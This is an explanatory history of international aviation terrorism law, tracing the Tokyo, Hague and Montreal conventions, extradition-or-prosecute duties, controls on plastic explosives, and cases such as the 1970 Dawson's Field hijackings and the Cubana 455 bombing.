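# Aviation Terrorism Treaties and Controls on Explosives After Bombings, 1963 to 2026

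## How aviation treaties and controls on explosives work

International law on aviation terrorism consists of a few treaties on hijacking, sabotage and attacks at airports, and technical standards on how airports and airlines guard against them. States negotiated the main treaties between 1963 and 1991, several of them soon after an attack. Most of these treaties cover which country may try a hijacker or bomber, and whether it must. Under the 1991 convention, manufacturers must add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives. Other bomb ingredients, including gunpowder and fertilizer, came under weaker rules, later rules or none.

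### ICAO and its standards

States drafted nearly all of these texts at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in Montreal. ICAO describes itself as a United Nations agency that helps 193 countries to cooperate. It was established by the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944. In Article 1, as printed in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), the parties recognize that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so ICAO has no police powers. It cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airport for poor safety, according to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021). Each country makes its own rules, and foreign airlines follow them when they fly in.

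Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention (text reproduced by PacLII, a database of Pacific law), states undertake to work towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules, and ICAO adopts international standards and recommended practices to that end. The article lists eleven subjects, from air traffic control to log books. It does not mention defence against attack, but it also covers other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency. That left room for Annex 17, the security standards that ICAO added three decades later.

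ICAO's Assembly, made up of all 193 member states, elects a governing Council of 40. The Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, which requires 27 states, then places it in an Annex to the Convention and sends it to every member. The standard takes effect unless a majority of members, at least 97, register their disapproval. According to ICAO's chart of the process, states have three months to disapprove, the standard becomes effective about four months after adoption, and states must apply it four months after that. ICAO estimates that the technical work before adoption takes about two years from the first proposal. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of which have little to do with terrorism.

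Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds an ICAO standard impracticable, or thinks it necessary to keep different rules, can depart from the standard without permission if it notifies ICAO of the difference. The ICAO Council then informs all the other states, which for some subjects can have practical consequences. Article 33 requires countries to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if these meet the minimum standards, so other countries may refuse aircraft and pilots from a state that falls short. The Convention attaches no such consequence to poor airport security, and ICAO began regular security audits only after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

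### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. A delegate's signature records agreement on the text. The state commits itself later by ratifying, which means completing its own constitutional procedure (often a vote in parliament) and depositing a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty. A state that did not sign can usually accede later, with the same effect. The duties apply only once the treaty enters into force, normally after a set number of ratifications. The Chicago Convention needed 26 and entered into force on 4 April 1947, thirty days after the twenty-sixth. Many countries must also pass a statute before their courts can apply the new rules.

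Amending a treaty takes even longer. Two-thirds of the ICAO Assembly must approve a change to the Chicago Convention, at least two-thirds of the member states must then ratify it, and it comes into force only for the states that have ratified it. In May 1984 the Assembly adopted Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but it did not come into force until October 1998. A modest 2016 amendment, which enlarged the Council from 36 states to 40, did not have enough ratifications until 12 June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it, according to ABC Color's *Organización de Aviación Civil Internacional convoca una asamblea para ampliar su Consejo* (2026). Either change would probably have taken only two or three years if it had been a standard.

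In exchange, a treaty is much harder to escape. The 1963 Tokyo Convention was the earliest of the treaties on crime aboard aircraft. Article 25, in Legal Tools' *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft* (1963), permits a reservation only on the settlement of disputes. A party cannot escape any other duty by writing to ICAO that its practice differs; it must denounce the whole treaty and wait six months.

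### Who may try a hijacker

The Tokyo Convention grew out of a legal problem with prosecuting crimes on aircraft. In 1956 an English judge heard a case about raw opium on a British aircraft flying between Bahrain and Singapore. He held that the drug regulations covered only acts committed in England, so there was no offence to try. Lloyd Jones (1982), in *Three International Conventions on Hijacking and Offences on Board Aircraft*, a handbook for Commonwealth governments, uses the case to show that a state needs both a court with power over the accused and a criminal law that applies where the accused acted.

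States usually claim jurisdiction over a crime because it happened on their territory or because the offender is their national. Some also claim it when the victim is their national, or when the act threatens their vital interests. For a very few crimes, piracy above all, any state may try anyone. Hijacking does not fit the legal definition of piracy, although the two look similar. Under the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas, pirates act for private ends, outside the jurisdiction of any state, and from one ship or aircraft against another. As Lloyd Jones points out, most hijackers have had political aims. Many strike in a country's airspace, and nearly all seize the aircraft they are aboard.

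In a hypothetical case, an airliner registered in country A leaves for country B. During the flight, a passenger who is a citizen of A draws a pistol and forces the pilot to land in country C. He tells the police there that he is fleeing a dictatorship, but country A wants him back.

Without a treaty, C is largely free to decide what happens to the hijacker. Its criminal law may well not cover what a foreigner did on a foreign aircraft before it entered C's airspace. C has no duty to extradite him to A unless the two states have an agreement, and these agreements commonly contain the political offence exception, which lets a state refuse to hand over a person whose crime it regards as political. C decides for itself what counts as political, so it can let the hijacker go if it sympathizes with him or merely dislikes A.

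The duty to extradite or prosecute closes most of this gap. C must first extend its own law to the hijacking, even if its only link with the crime is that the hijacker is on its soil. C can still refuse to extradite him, for example because it considers the crime political, but it must then submit the case to its own prosecutors. The prosecutors may find the evidence too weak, and C's judges may acquit him or pass a light sentence. States first accepted this duty for hijackers in the Hague Convention of 1970.

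The invented case resembles real ones. From 1947 people hijacked aircraft out of Romania, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria to reach the West, and Western governments gave them asylum. When Czechoslovakia asked for a hijacker back, the United States answered that no treaty or rule of international law gave a basis for extradition, and that its practice was not to prosecute political offenders. *Plane Hijackings between Cuba and the United States* (Porat, 2024) traces the same policy through the flights from Cuba after Fidel Castro took power. In one of these hijackings, a guard was murdered, and the United States offered the nine people responsible asylum and neither extradited nor tried them.

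The exception to extradition protects political refugees, though by 1961, when hijackers began to take American aircraft to Havana, it looked like hypocrisy. Richard Witkin, who covered aviation for *The New York Times*, warned that year that sending every hijacker home would weaken political asylum. Someone who had fled a police state could face much worse than a fair trial if returned. But without a duty to prosecute, the exception could leave the murder of a guard during an escape unpunished. The "extradite or prosecute" rule is meant to let the state of landing protect the refugee from his government and still try him for what he did on board.

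### What the Tokyo Convention required and left out

In August 1961 the United States and Cuba exchanged a Cuban patrol boat held in Miami for an Eastern Air Lines airliner held in Havana. Cuba had also proposed that each side return the hijackers, but the Kennedy administration refused, as Porat recounts. The treaty that states agreed on in Tokyo two years later likewise required the return of hijacked aircraft but not of hijackers.

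Hijacking was almost an afterthought in the 1963 Tokyo Convention. ICAO's Legal Committee had been studying crime on board aircraft since 1956, and its draft dealt with ordinary offences and order in the cabin. The final text requires the state of registration to establish jurisdiction over offences on its aircraft, which resolves the jurisdictional problem in the opium case. The captain may restrain a dangerous passenger, put him off at the next stop or deliver him to the police, and is immune from lawsuits over these actions if he follows the rules. Article 11, the only article on hijacking, originated in proposals the American and Venezuelan delegations made in Rome in 1962.

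In the invented case, the Tokyo Convention gives C some firm duties. C must take all appropriate measures to restore control of the aircraft to the captain, let the passengers and crew continue their journey as soon as practicable, and return the aircraft and its cargo to those entitled to them. It must hold an enquiry and, if the circumstances warrant, take the hijacker into custody for as long as it reasonably takes to start criminal or extradition proceedings. It must also report its findings to A and say whether it intends to exercise jurisdiction.

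The Convention defines no crime of hijacking and does not require C, or any other party, to punish hijackers. Article 16 treats an offence on board as if it had also taken place in the state of registration, which helps A if it already has an extradition treaty with C, but under the same article the Convention creates no obligation to extradite. Under Article 2, no state has to act against political offences unless safety on board is at stake. If C opens no proceedings and the hijacker wants to travel on, Article 15 leaves him free to go wherever he chooses, so C can let him leave without breaching the Convention.

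According to Lloyd Jones, the 1963 Tokyo Convention's achievement was to ensure that at least one state always has jurisdiction over an offence on board an aircraft registered in a member state. This helps against smugglers and violent drunks, who usually land in a country that doesn't want to keep them. It does little against a hijacker, who picks his destination because the government there will not send him back. Even the state of registration, as Lloyd Jones reads the treaty, must establish jurisdiction but has no duty to use it.

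States were also slow to join. The treaty needed only twelve ratifications and a ninety-day wait to enter into force, but it did not do so until 4 December 1969, more than six years after the signing. The Netherlands became bound later, on 12 February 1970, according to *Convention on offences and certain other acts committed on board aircraft* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty record. By 2019 the treaty had 187 parties, according to *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft* (2019) from CAAT, Thailand's civil aviation authority. A treaty that requires little can eventually attract almost every state, so a long list of parties is weak evidence that it changed what governments do.

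### Four kinds of response and three kinds of input control

Governments have responded to hijackings and bombings in four ways, one of which is criminal-law duties like those in the Tokyo and Hague conventions. These duties apply after an attack, so they can prevent attacks only by deterrence, and they depend on whichever country holds the suspect.

Before take-off, guards search passengers and cabin bags, machines examine checked luggage, and airlines practise bag matching, which means that no checked bag flies unless its owner has boarded or staff have cleared the bag separately. Screening has a major political advantage over criminal law because nobody has to decide whether a person carrying a pistol is a terrorist or a refugee. Its weakness is that a bag accepted at an airport with lax screening can travel on to an airport with strict screening.

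A third response is to pressure governments that shelter hijackers or sponsor bombers, for example by cutting air links or restricting trade. The Chicago Convention offers little help with this. Articles 87 and 88 require states to close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling in a dispute, and the Assembly to suspend the vote of a state in default. But these penalties follow from disputes about the Convention and its Annexes, and the 1944 text contains no duty concerning hijackers. States that wanted to punish a government for harbouring hijackers had to act alone, in a group, or through the UN Security Council.

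Input controls are binding rules on how people make, mark, sell, move or hold a material or component that attackers need. Controls on explosives take three forms, which apply at different times and burden different people.

The 1991 convention relies on detection agents, which are volatile chemicals that manufacturers mix into plastic explosives so that dogs or machines can find them. Explosives such as Semtex need an agent because their main ingredients give off very little vapour. The agent helps only if airports screen for it, and it doesn't help detect old unmarked stock or homemade explosives.

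An identification taggant is a coded additive that has to survive the explosion. Investigators recover it from the debris and read the code to learn which company made the explosive and when. Sales records may then lead them from that batch to a buyer. If the records are poor or the bomber stole the explosive, the trail can end at the manufacturer or the victim of the theft. The taggant cannot stop the bomb that carries it, so its value lies in arrests and any deterrence they produce. American writers often use "taggant" for detection agents as well, so readers may need to check which type an argument is about.

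Limits on access restrict who can get a material without changing the material itself. A seller may have to see a licence, check a buyer's identity, record the sale or refuse to sell large quantities. This is the usual approach to precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be used to make explosives. Fertilizer is the best-known example. A rule on fertilizer affects every shop that stocks it and every farmer who buys it by the tonne, whereas a requirement to add a detection agent to plastic explosives burdens the fairly small number of factories that make them.

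## The hijackings of 1968–1970 and the Hague Convention

The Tokyo Convention still lacked its twelfth ratification when hijackings, once rare, became almost weekly. Lloyd Jones's chapter on the treaty that followed, published as the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, lists 67 hijackings from 1930 to 1967, then 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. Porat gives 85 for 1969, 40 of them on American airlines, and 326 attempts worldwide from 1968 to 1972, or one every 5.6 days. Poulantzas (1971), in *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, gives only 30 for 1968, including failed attempts, but no more than eight for any year from 1959 to 1967. The compilers probably disagreed about what to count, but every list shows a clear jump.

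### From flights to Cuba to hostage-taking

Most of these hijackers wanted transport. Of the 30 cases that Poulantzas lists for 1968, 24 were attempts to reach Cuba, and there were as many such attempts in the first four months of 1969. Colombia had 14 attempts in 1969, second only to the United States, many by people who admired Castro's revolution and wanted to join it. A hijacking to Havana put an armed man in the cockpit, but by 1970 the Cuban authorities usually sent the aircraft back within six to eight hours and charged the airline about $5,000 in airport fees.

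In July 1968, three members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a Marxist-Leninist group, seized El Al flight 426 from Rome to Tel Aviv and forced it to land at Algiers. (Poulantzas dates the hijacking to the 22nd, Porat to the 23rd.) The hijackers held twelve Israeli men for a month, until Israel agreed to exchange them for Arab prisoners. Porat considers this the first hijacking meant to win publicity and free prisoners rather than to reach a destination.

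Others copied the method. In the summer of 1970, six members of the Amman-based Popular Struggle Front seized an Olympic Airways airliner and threatened to blow it up at Athens unless Greece freed seven prisoners. The Greek authorities promised to free them within a month, the aircraft left for Cairo, and Greece released the seven as promised.

A duty to prosecute mainly deters hijackers who want to reach another country, who may not set out if every likely destination would put them on trial. Hijackers who take hostages to free imprisoned comrades have less to fear from the courts, because they can also demand safe passage for themselves. Each guerrilla in a European prison also gave his organization a reason to hijack another aircraft.

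### Drafting the treaty, 1968–1970

In September 1968 the ICAO Assembly asked the Council to study how to prevent hijacking. Two months later Frank Loy, a deputy assistant secretary of state, took an American proposal to Montreal. The State Department had decided that the scale of the crime now outweighed the right of asylum, reversing the position it had taken with Czechoslovakia and Cuba. It wanted a protocol to the Tokyo Convention that would bar parties from giving a hijacker asylum and require them to try him or send him home for trial. In return, the hijacker would have immunity for every crime except the hijacking.

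Porat describes fierce opposition to the American plan from governments with little else in common. Denmark and Britain objected, which Porat associates with a long tradition of respect for human rights. Algeria, where several armed groups found shelter after hijackings, also objected. South American governments, which were used to taking in one another's dissidents, withheld their support.

ICAO meanwhile drafted a separate treaty. A subcommittee of thirteen states met in Montreal in February 1969 and again in September and October. The full Legal Committee revised the text in February and March 1970. An extraordinary session of the ICAO Assembly passed a resolution on speedy ratification that June, six months before the treaty was adopted.

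On 6 September 1970, PFLP hijackers seized three New York-bound airliners, operated by Swissair, TWA and Pan Am, with more than 400 passengers in total, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. A fourth attempt, on an El Al flight, failed when Israeli security agents killed one of the two attackers in mid-air. The TWA and Swissair jets landed at Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip near Zarqa in Jordan. Three days later, the PFLP seized a British airliner.

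The hijackers at first held 305 passengers and crew from the TWA and Swissair jets. They released about 80 women, children and old people, and in exchange for the rest demanded the release of seven guerrillas held by Britain, Switzerland and West Germany. All seven went free. The hijackers blew up the Pan Am jumbo jet at Cairo, and destroyed the TWA and Swissair jets in Jordan before their ultimatum had expired. Rules that bind the state of landing do little good when that state has lost control of the runway, as Jordan had. Poulantzas argues that Jordan bore no legal responsibility for the hostages, since its forces could not intervene without endangering them.

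On 9 September the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 286 (1970)* without a vote. The resolution appealed for the release of all passengers and crews and called on states to take "all possible legal steps" against further hijackings. It created no new offence and named no government. On 25 November the UN General Assembly's *Aerial hijacking or interference with civil air travel* (1970) condemned all hijackings "without exception whatsoever", called on states to provide for prosecution or extradition, and urged them to make the coming Hague conference a success.

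Porat credits the September hijackings with winning support for a weakened form of the American plan. They may well have won votes, but the project predated them. The Legal Committee had finished its draft six months earlier, so governments that wanted to respond already had a nearly complete text.

The conference opened on 1 December 1970 with 77 states. Eastern bloc delegates argued for mandatory extradition. The American and Soviet delegations wanted to emphasize that hijacking is a serious crime and not a political offence, whatever its motive. The United States also proposed that the state where the aircraft was registered should have first claim on the hijacker. The final treaty does not make extradition mandatory, has no clause on political offences, and does not rank states' claims to the hijacker.

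Tanzania and Algeria voted against the wording of Article 7, which contains the duty to prosecute, and thirteen other states abstained, including Chile, Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia. Anthony Royle, a Foreign Office minister, told the UK Parliament that 73 states had voted for the whole treaty and two, Algeria and Chile, had abstained. Poulantzas gives the number in favour as 74 and notes that El Salvador's delegate was absent through illness. Chile said it abstained because its government had just changed and there had been no time to get instructions. Algeria objected on principle that the treaty took no account of the hijacker's motives.

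### What counts as hijacking

Under Article 1, anyone on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully seizes or takes control of it by force, threats or any other form of intimidation commits the offence. So does anyone on board who attempts this or acts as an accomplice. Flight begins when all the external doors are closed after boarding and ends when one of them is opened for people to get off. After a forced landing, flight is treated as continuing until the authorities take charge of the aircraft.

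This definition does not cover stealing an aircraft without force or threat, as when someone bribes the crew to fly elsewhere or the crew themselves decide to. In April 1958 a Cuban crew flew twelve unsuspecting passengers to Miami and asked for asylum. The press wrote that they "stole their own plane", but they would not have been hijackers under the Hague Convention.

The offence also excludes everyone on the ground. A man who plants a bomb on board and then threatens by radio to set it off does not commit it, and neither does someone who smuggles guns aboard and leaves before take-off. Some delegates tried and failed to include accomplices on the ground. The Commonwealth Secretariat's commentary describes the limit as regrettable but not very harmful, since police can usually arrest a smuggler under local law. The Montreal Convention of 1971 covered the bomber who threatens by radio, and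 a 2010 protocol widened the hijacking offence.

Article 3 excludes military, customs and police aircraft. The treaty generally applies only if the aircraft takes off or actually lands outside its state of registration. The scheduled destination makes no difference, so an American domestic flight forced to Havana is covered. The duties on custody, prosecution and extradition apply even when a hijacked flight never leaves its own country, if the hijacker is later found in another country.

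Article 2 requires "severe penalties" but sets no minimum. According to Poulantzas, national laws at the time set an average prison term of about ten years, and courts usually imposed five to seven. An Austrian court gave one year to a man who had hijacked a Czechoslovak aircraft to Linz, while a hijacker convicted by an American jury got life in prison for a flight to Havana. Days after the conference, a Soviet court in Leningrad sentenced two people to death for plotting to take a small aircraft to Sweden. The Soviet authorities defended the trial by pointing to the UN resolutions on hijacking, but commuted the death sentences after protests abroad.

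### Jurisdiction wherever the hijacker is found

Article 4 requires a state to establish jurisdiction in four situations:

- The aircraft is registered there.
- The aircraft lands there with the hijacker still on board.
- The operator has its main place of business there and has leased the aircraft without a crew.
- The hijacker is present there, and the state does not extradite him to any of the states above.

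The fourth rule matters most for country C in the earlier example. C must change its law beforehand because it cannot know which hijacker will land there or whether another country will request his extradition. Britain's Hijacking Act of 1971 therefore applies to a hijacker "whatever his nationality" and wherever the aircraft is registered.

The duty even covers hijackings whose only link to a party is the hijacker's presence on its territory. Suppose a citizen of one state hijacks a second state's aircraft over a third, and none of the three has joined the treaty. A party that finds him on its territory must still either extradite him or submit the case for prosecution. The Commonwealth Secretariat's commentary concludes that this comes very close to the universal jurisdiction that applies to piracy, and finds no rule of customary law against it.

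When several states claim the same hijacker, the treaty does not rank them. The state that holds him chooses.

### The duty to submit the case

Under Article 6, a state must immediately make a preliminary enquiry when a hijacker is on its territory. If it is satisfied that "the circumstances so warrant", it must also take him into custody or otherwise make sure that he stays. According to the commentary, this condition is hard to explain because Article 7 appears to leave no case in which the circumstances would not warrant custody or similar measures. The state must also notify the hijacker's own country and the state of registration, and tell them whether it intends to exercise jurisdiction.

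Under Article 7, a state where an alleged hijacker is found must either extradite the suspect or submit the case, "without exception whatsoever", to its competent authorities for the purpose of prosecution. Those authorities must decide as they would for "any ordinary offence of a serious nature" under their own law.

As a compromise, states accepted a duty to submit the case to their authorities but, as Porat points out, not a duty to prosecute. A foreign ministry can no longer simply declare the hijacker a refugee and let him go, as the United States had done with the killers of the Cuban guard. But a dropped case, an acquittal or a light sentence does not breach the treaty if the authorities acted in good faith.

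Cheng (1972), in *The Hague Convention on Hijacking of Aircraft 1970*, calls Article 7 by itself "virtually meaningless". Prosecutors cannot act on a case unless their own law makes the hijacking a crime, so Article 7 depends on states first implementing Articles 2 and 4. In its commentary, however, the Commonwealth Secretariat expects prosecution in the vast majority of cases, because prosecutors must treat hijacking like other serious crimes. This prediction is based on the legal wording rather than a count of trials, and it is most plausible where prosecutors are independent. A government that controls its prosecutors can send them a case and ensure that they do not pursue it, and an outsider would find it difficult to prove bad faith.

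### Extradition without a duty to extradite

Article 8 makes extradition easier without making it compulsory. It adds hijacking to the extraditable offences in every existing extradition treaty between the parties and commits them to including it in future ones. If a state extradites only under a treaty and has none with the country making the request, it may choose to treat the Hague Convention as one. States that extradite without a treaty must recognize hijacking as an extraditable offence between themselves.

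Many extradition treaties apply only to crimes committed on the territory of the requesting state, which is a problem when a hijacking occurs over the high seas. For extradition purposes, Article 8 therefore treats the hijacking as if it had also taken place in the state of registration, the state of landing and, for an aircraft leased without crew, the operator's state.

Extradition remains subject to the law of the state that receives the request, and that law may include the political offence exception. The Convention mentions neither the exception nor asylum. A state that tries a hijacker instead of extraditing him can therefore let him stay after he has served his sentence. The Commonwealth Secretariat's commentary defends the omission as realistic, arguing that few governments would have joined a treaty that forced them to extradite.

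Past practice suggests that they would have balked. Poulantzas found very few cases in which a state had extradited a hijacker who asked it for asylum, and nearly all were between governments on friendly terms. Yugoslavia returned three men to Algeria in 1970, where a court sentenced two of them to twelve years and the third to six. Saudi Arabia sent two brothers back to Egypt after King Faisal intervened. But Italy, although a US ally, refused to return Raffaele Minichiello, a young US Marine who had hijacked a TWA airliner to Rome in October 1969. An Italian court sentenced him to seven and a half years instead. Article 7 would have allowed both the Yugoslav and the Italian responses.

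The United States pursued some of its aims through bilateral treaties. During 1970 it signed extradition treaties with New Zealand, France, Spain, Italy and other countries to make hijacking extraditable and to create a presumption that it is a common crime, not a political one. These treaties could help the United States extradite a hijacker from Rome or Madrid, but not from Havana.

The remaining duties are lighter. Article 9 largely repeats the Tokyo rules on returning the aircraft and letting the passengers continue. Article 11 requires states to report to the ICAO Council what they did with the hijacker, including the result of any trial. Disputes go to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out when it joins. The Convention provides no penalty for a government that shelters a hijacker.

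### Entry into force and membership

States signed the Hague Convention on 16 December 1970, about 27 months after the ICAO Assembly's first request. It needed only ten ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 14 October 1971, ten months after signature. The Tokyo Convention, which required much less of governments, had taken more than six years from signature to enter into force.

Cheng counted 15 parties to the Hague Convention soon afterwards, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Israel and Jordan. Britain had passed its Hijacking Act in August 1971 and ratified the convention in December. By early 1982 there were 100 parties. Algeria, which had abstained because the treaty ignored motives, acceded in October 1995, according to the Dutch government's table of parties, *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*. Cuba, which preferred to deal with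 the United States directly, did not join until after September 11, 2001.

The signing did not end the wave of hijackings. Subtracting the hijackings of 1968 and 1969 from Porat's figure of 326 attempts leaves roughly 200 for 1970 to 1972. These figures are a poor test of whether the Convention deterred anyone, because they come from different counts and the Convention bound only a few states, and only during the last fifteen months of that period. They do show that hijacking attempts remained frequent after most governments had agreed that hijackers should face prosecution.

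## Aircraft sabotage, airport attacks and the Montreal treaties of 1971 and 1988

The Hague Convention covered only the seizure of aircraft, so it did not apply to a bomber who hid explosives in the hold and stayed on the ground. If he fled abroad, no treaty required the country that found him to extradite or prosecute him. Lloyd Jones cites an ICAO estimate that explosives on board destroyed 22 aircraft and killed more than 400 people between 1949 and 1970.

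### The bombings of 21 February 1970

On 21 February 1970, a bomb exploded in the forward hold of an Austrian Airlines Caravelle about twenty minutes after it left Frankfurt for Vienna. The blast tore a hole about three feet by two in the bottom of the fuselage, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Sud Aviation SE-210 Caravelle VI-R OE-LCU, Saturday 21 February 1970*. The aircraft returned safely to Frankfurt, and all 38 people on board survived.

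The same day, Swissair flight 330 left Zurich for Tel Aviv with 38 passengers and nine crew. A bomb with an altitude trigger exploded in the rear cargo compartment. Swissinfo's *Unanswered questions remain in 1970 Swissair crash* recounts that the crew turned back but could not see their instruments through the smoke in the cockpit. The aircraft lost electrical power and crashed in a wood at Würenlingen, killing everyone on board.

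The main suspect, identified within days, was a Jordanian who had allegedly handed in the bomb at Munich. He apparently meant it for an Israeli aircraft, and it reached the Swissair flight only because of a diversion. Despite arrest warrants, neither he nor any other suspect ever stood trial. Robert Akeret, the Swiss investigator, later complained that the government in Bern had thrown a "cloak of silence" over the case. Prosecutors closed it for good in 2000. Aviation Safety Network says they did so because the authorities could not identify and arrest the attackers.

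Switzerland could try someone for 47 deaths on its own soil without a treaty, but it needed custody of the suspect. Whichever country he had gone to was free to ignore a request to hand him over.

European aviation officials responded to the bombings with an emergency meeting in March and proposed security measures, which the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, welcomed. In June the ICAO Assembly held an extraordinary session in Montreal in response and told the Legal Committee to draft a convention on sabotage. The committee had already drafted a hijacking convention, which was awaiting the conference at The Hague.

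### The five acts in the Montreal Convention

On 23 September 1971, 31 states signed the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Civil Aviation, usually called the Montreal Convention. Under Article 1, a person commits an offence if he unlawfully and intentionally does any of the following:

- He commits violence against someone on board an aircraft in flight, in a way likely to endanger the aircraft.
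- He destroys an aircraft in service, or damages it so that it cannot fly or is likely to be unsafe in flight.
- He places on an aircraft in service, or causes someone else to place there, a device or substance likely to do such damage.
- He destroys, damages or interferes with air navigation facilities, if this is likely to endanger aircraft in flight.
- He passes on information that he knows to be false and thereby endangers an aircraft in flight.

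The 1971 Montreal Convention also makes attempts and complicity offences, and neither the offender nor an accomplice has to be on board. It therefore covers a person who smuggles explosives onto an aircraft and then leaves, a case the delegates at The Hague had declined to cover.

The third act, placing a device, is the most relevant to bombings. The offence is complete once the bomb is on the aircraft, even if it never explodes. Lloyd Jones reads Article 1 as requiring the offender to intend the act but not its consequences. On this reading, a courier who knowingly put a bomb on board could not defend himself by claiming that he expected it to explode after everyone had got off.

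Other acts have a higher threshold. A stabbing in the cabin is an offence under the convention only if it is likely to endanger the aircraft. Otherwise it falls under ordinary criminal law. Giving false information is an offence only if it actually endangers a flight. The drafters had in mind false signals that lure an aircraft off course, and a hoax call that only delays one at the gate would probably not qualify. The rule on navigation facilities applies only to those used for international flights, but Lloyd Jones thinks it probably covers jamming radio signals.

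An aircraft is "in service" from the moment ground staff or crew begin to prepare it for a specific flight until twenty-four hours after landing. This period is longer than "in flight", which has the same meaning as in the Hague Convention, and includes the hours when cleaners, caterers and baggage handlers have access to the aircraft.

The definition still leaves out an aircraft that has stood in a hangar for two days. If a saboteur damages it there and it crashes later, Lloyd Jones thinks the saboteur has committed an offence, because the aircraft is destroyed while in service. He is less sure about a bomb hidden before preflight preparations begin, since the text refers to placing a device on an aircraft "in service". He prefers to read it as covering a bomb that is still there when service starts, and warns that any other reading would leave an important gap.

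### What the drafters copied and what they changed

Much of the rest of the Montreal Convention comes from the Hague Convention. Both require states to punish the offences with severe penalties. Article 7, which requires states to extradite a suspect or submit the case to prosecutors, and the extradition provisions in Article 8 are identical in the two treaties. The rules on custody and preliminary enquiries are virtually identical. Both treaties also needed ten ratifications.

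Delegates had to adapt the rule on which flights the treaty covers. The Hague test does not count a flight's intended destination, so it would have excluded Swissair 330, a Swiss aircraft that took off from Zurich and crashed in Switzerland. The Montreal Convention includes the intended place of landing, which for that flight was Tel Aviv. It also applies if the offender commits the act outside the state of registration or is later found in another country.

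Article 5 keeps the four grounds of jurisdiction from the Hague Convention and adds the place where the offence occurred, a necessary ground in a treaty that covers people on the ground. The draft had also required jurisdiction for any state affected by an offence. The conference rejected this requirement, and Lloyd Jones approves of the decision because he considers the idea vague.

States must establish jurisdiction based solely on a suspect's presence for violence on board, destroying an aircraft and placing a device, but not for attacks on navigation facilities or passing false information. A state that finds someone who wrecked a radio beacon abroad must still submit the case to its prosecutors if it does not extradite him, but they may have no law to charge him under. Cheng's complaint that the duty to prosecute is virtually meaningless by itself applies fully here.

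Borrowing text from the Hague Convention probably saved the drafters of the Montreal Convention a good deal of time. The Legal Committee finished the Hague draft about eighteen months after the Assembly's first request. The Montreal draft took about four months, from the Assembly of June 1970 to a meeting in London that September and October. The Hague Convention took 27 months from request to signature, and the Montreal Convention took 15. The bombings and the September hijackings also put pressure on governments, so it is unclear from the dates alone how much the copying contributed. But by 1971 states had already argued over mandatory extradition, political motives and the ranking of claims, and the Montreal conference could adopt the same compromises instead of negotiating them again.

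The 1971 Montreal Convention also adopted the weaknesses of earlier treaties, including the lack of any penalty for a government that shelters a bomber. It lets even the suspect's own government choose between extradition and prosecution, and Libya later invoked this choice at the International Court of Justice in the Lockerbie case.

The convention has few provisions for preventing bombings. Article 10 requires states to try to take "all practicable measures" to prevent the offences, and Article 12 requires a state that has reason to expect an attack to pass what it knows to the states concerned. Neither article requires baggage searches, and the convention does not restrict who may make or buy explosives.

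The 1971 Montreal Convention entered into force on 26 January 1973, sixteen months after signature, according to ICAO's list of parties, *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*. Lloyd Jones counted 96 parties in the early 1980s. There are now 190, and the latest, Somalia, joined in March 2025. Some of the states closest to the 1970 bombings were slow to ratify. Jordan ratified in February 1973 and Austria a year later, but Switzerland and West Germany waited until 1978.

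### Cubana 455 as a criminal case

On 6 October 1976, bombs brought down Cubana flight 455 off Barbados soon after it took off for Jamaica, killing all 73 people on board. Two Venezuelans, Hernán Ricardo and Freddy Lugo, had boarded in Trinidad, left the aircraft in Barbados and flown back to Trinidad, where police arrested them. Venezuelan authorities arrested two Cuban exiles in Caracas, Luis Posada Carriles and Orlando Bosch, on suspicion of organizing the attack.

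The Montreal Convention fitted this crime well, since the bombers had left the aircraft before it blew up. But it bound only some of the countries involved. Trinidad and Tobago and Guyana had joined in 1972, and Barbados had ratified on 6 August 1976, two months before the bombing. Venezuela did not ratify until 1983, and Cuba, whose airline and citizens were the main victims, did not join until 2001.

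Trinidad therefore had to extradite the two men in its custody or submit the case to its prosecutors. If they planted the bombs on the flight from Trinidad, Barbados also had to establish jurisdiction, because the aircraft landed there with them still on board. These duties applied even though Cuba was outside the treaty. The governments concerned agreed that Venezuela, which the convention did not yet bind, should try all four suspects, and Trinidad handed over Ricardo and Lugo.

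The proceedings lasted a decade. A Venezuelan military court acquitted the four in 1980, but the case then passed to the civilian courts. Posada escaped from prison in 1985, before the civilian courts reached a verdict. In 1986 a court sentenced Ricardo and Lugo to twenty years and acquitted Bosch.

Venezuela finally ratified the convention with a reservation that it would consider "clearly political motives" when deciding whether to refuse extradition or prosecution, unless the offender had extorted money or injured someone. Britain and Italy replied in 1985 that they considered the reservation invalid because it limited the duty to prosecute. Venezuela answered that its constitution guaranteed asylum. The reservation would not have helped the Cubana suspects, because of the exception for injury, but it could have protected a saboteur who wrecked an empty aircraft for a political cause.

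The convention did bind the United States, where Posada turned up in 2005. Venezuela asked for his extradition. An immigration judge barred his deportation to Venezuela or Cuba, ruling that he might face torture there. American prosecutors charged him with lying to immigration officials, and a Texas jury acquitted him in 2011. They never charged him with the bombing, and he died in Florida in 2018.

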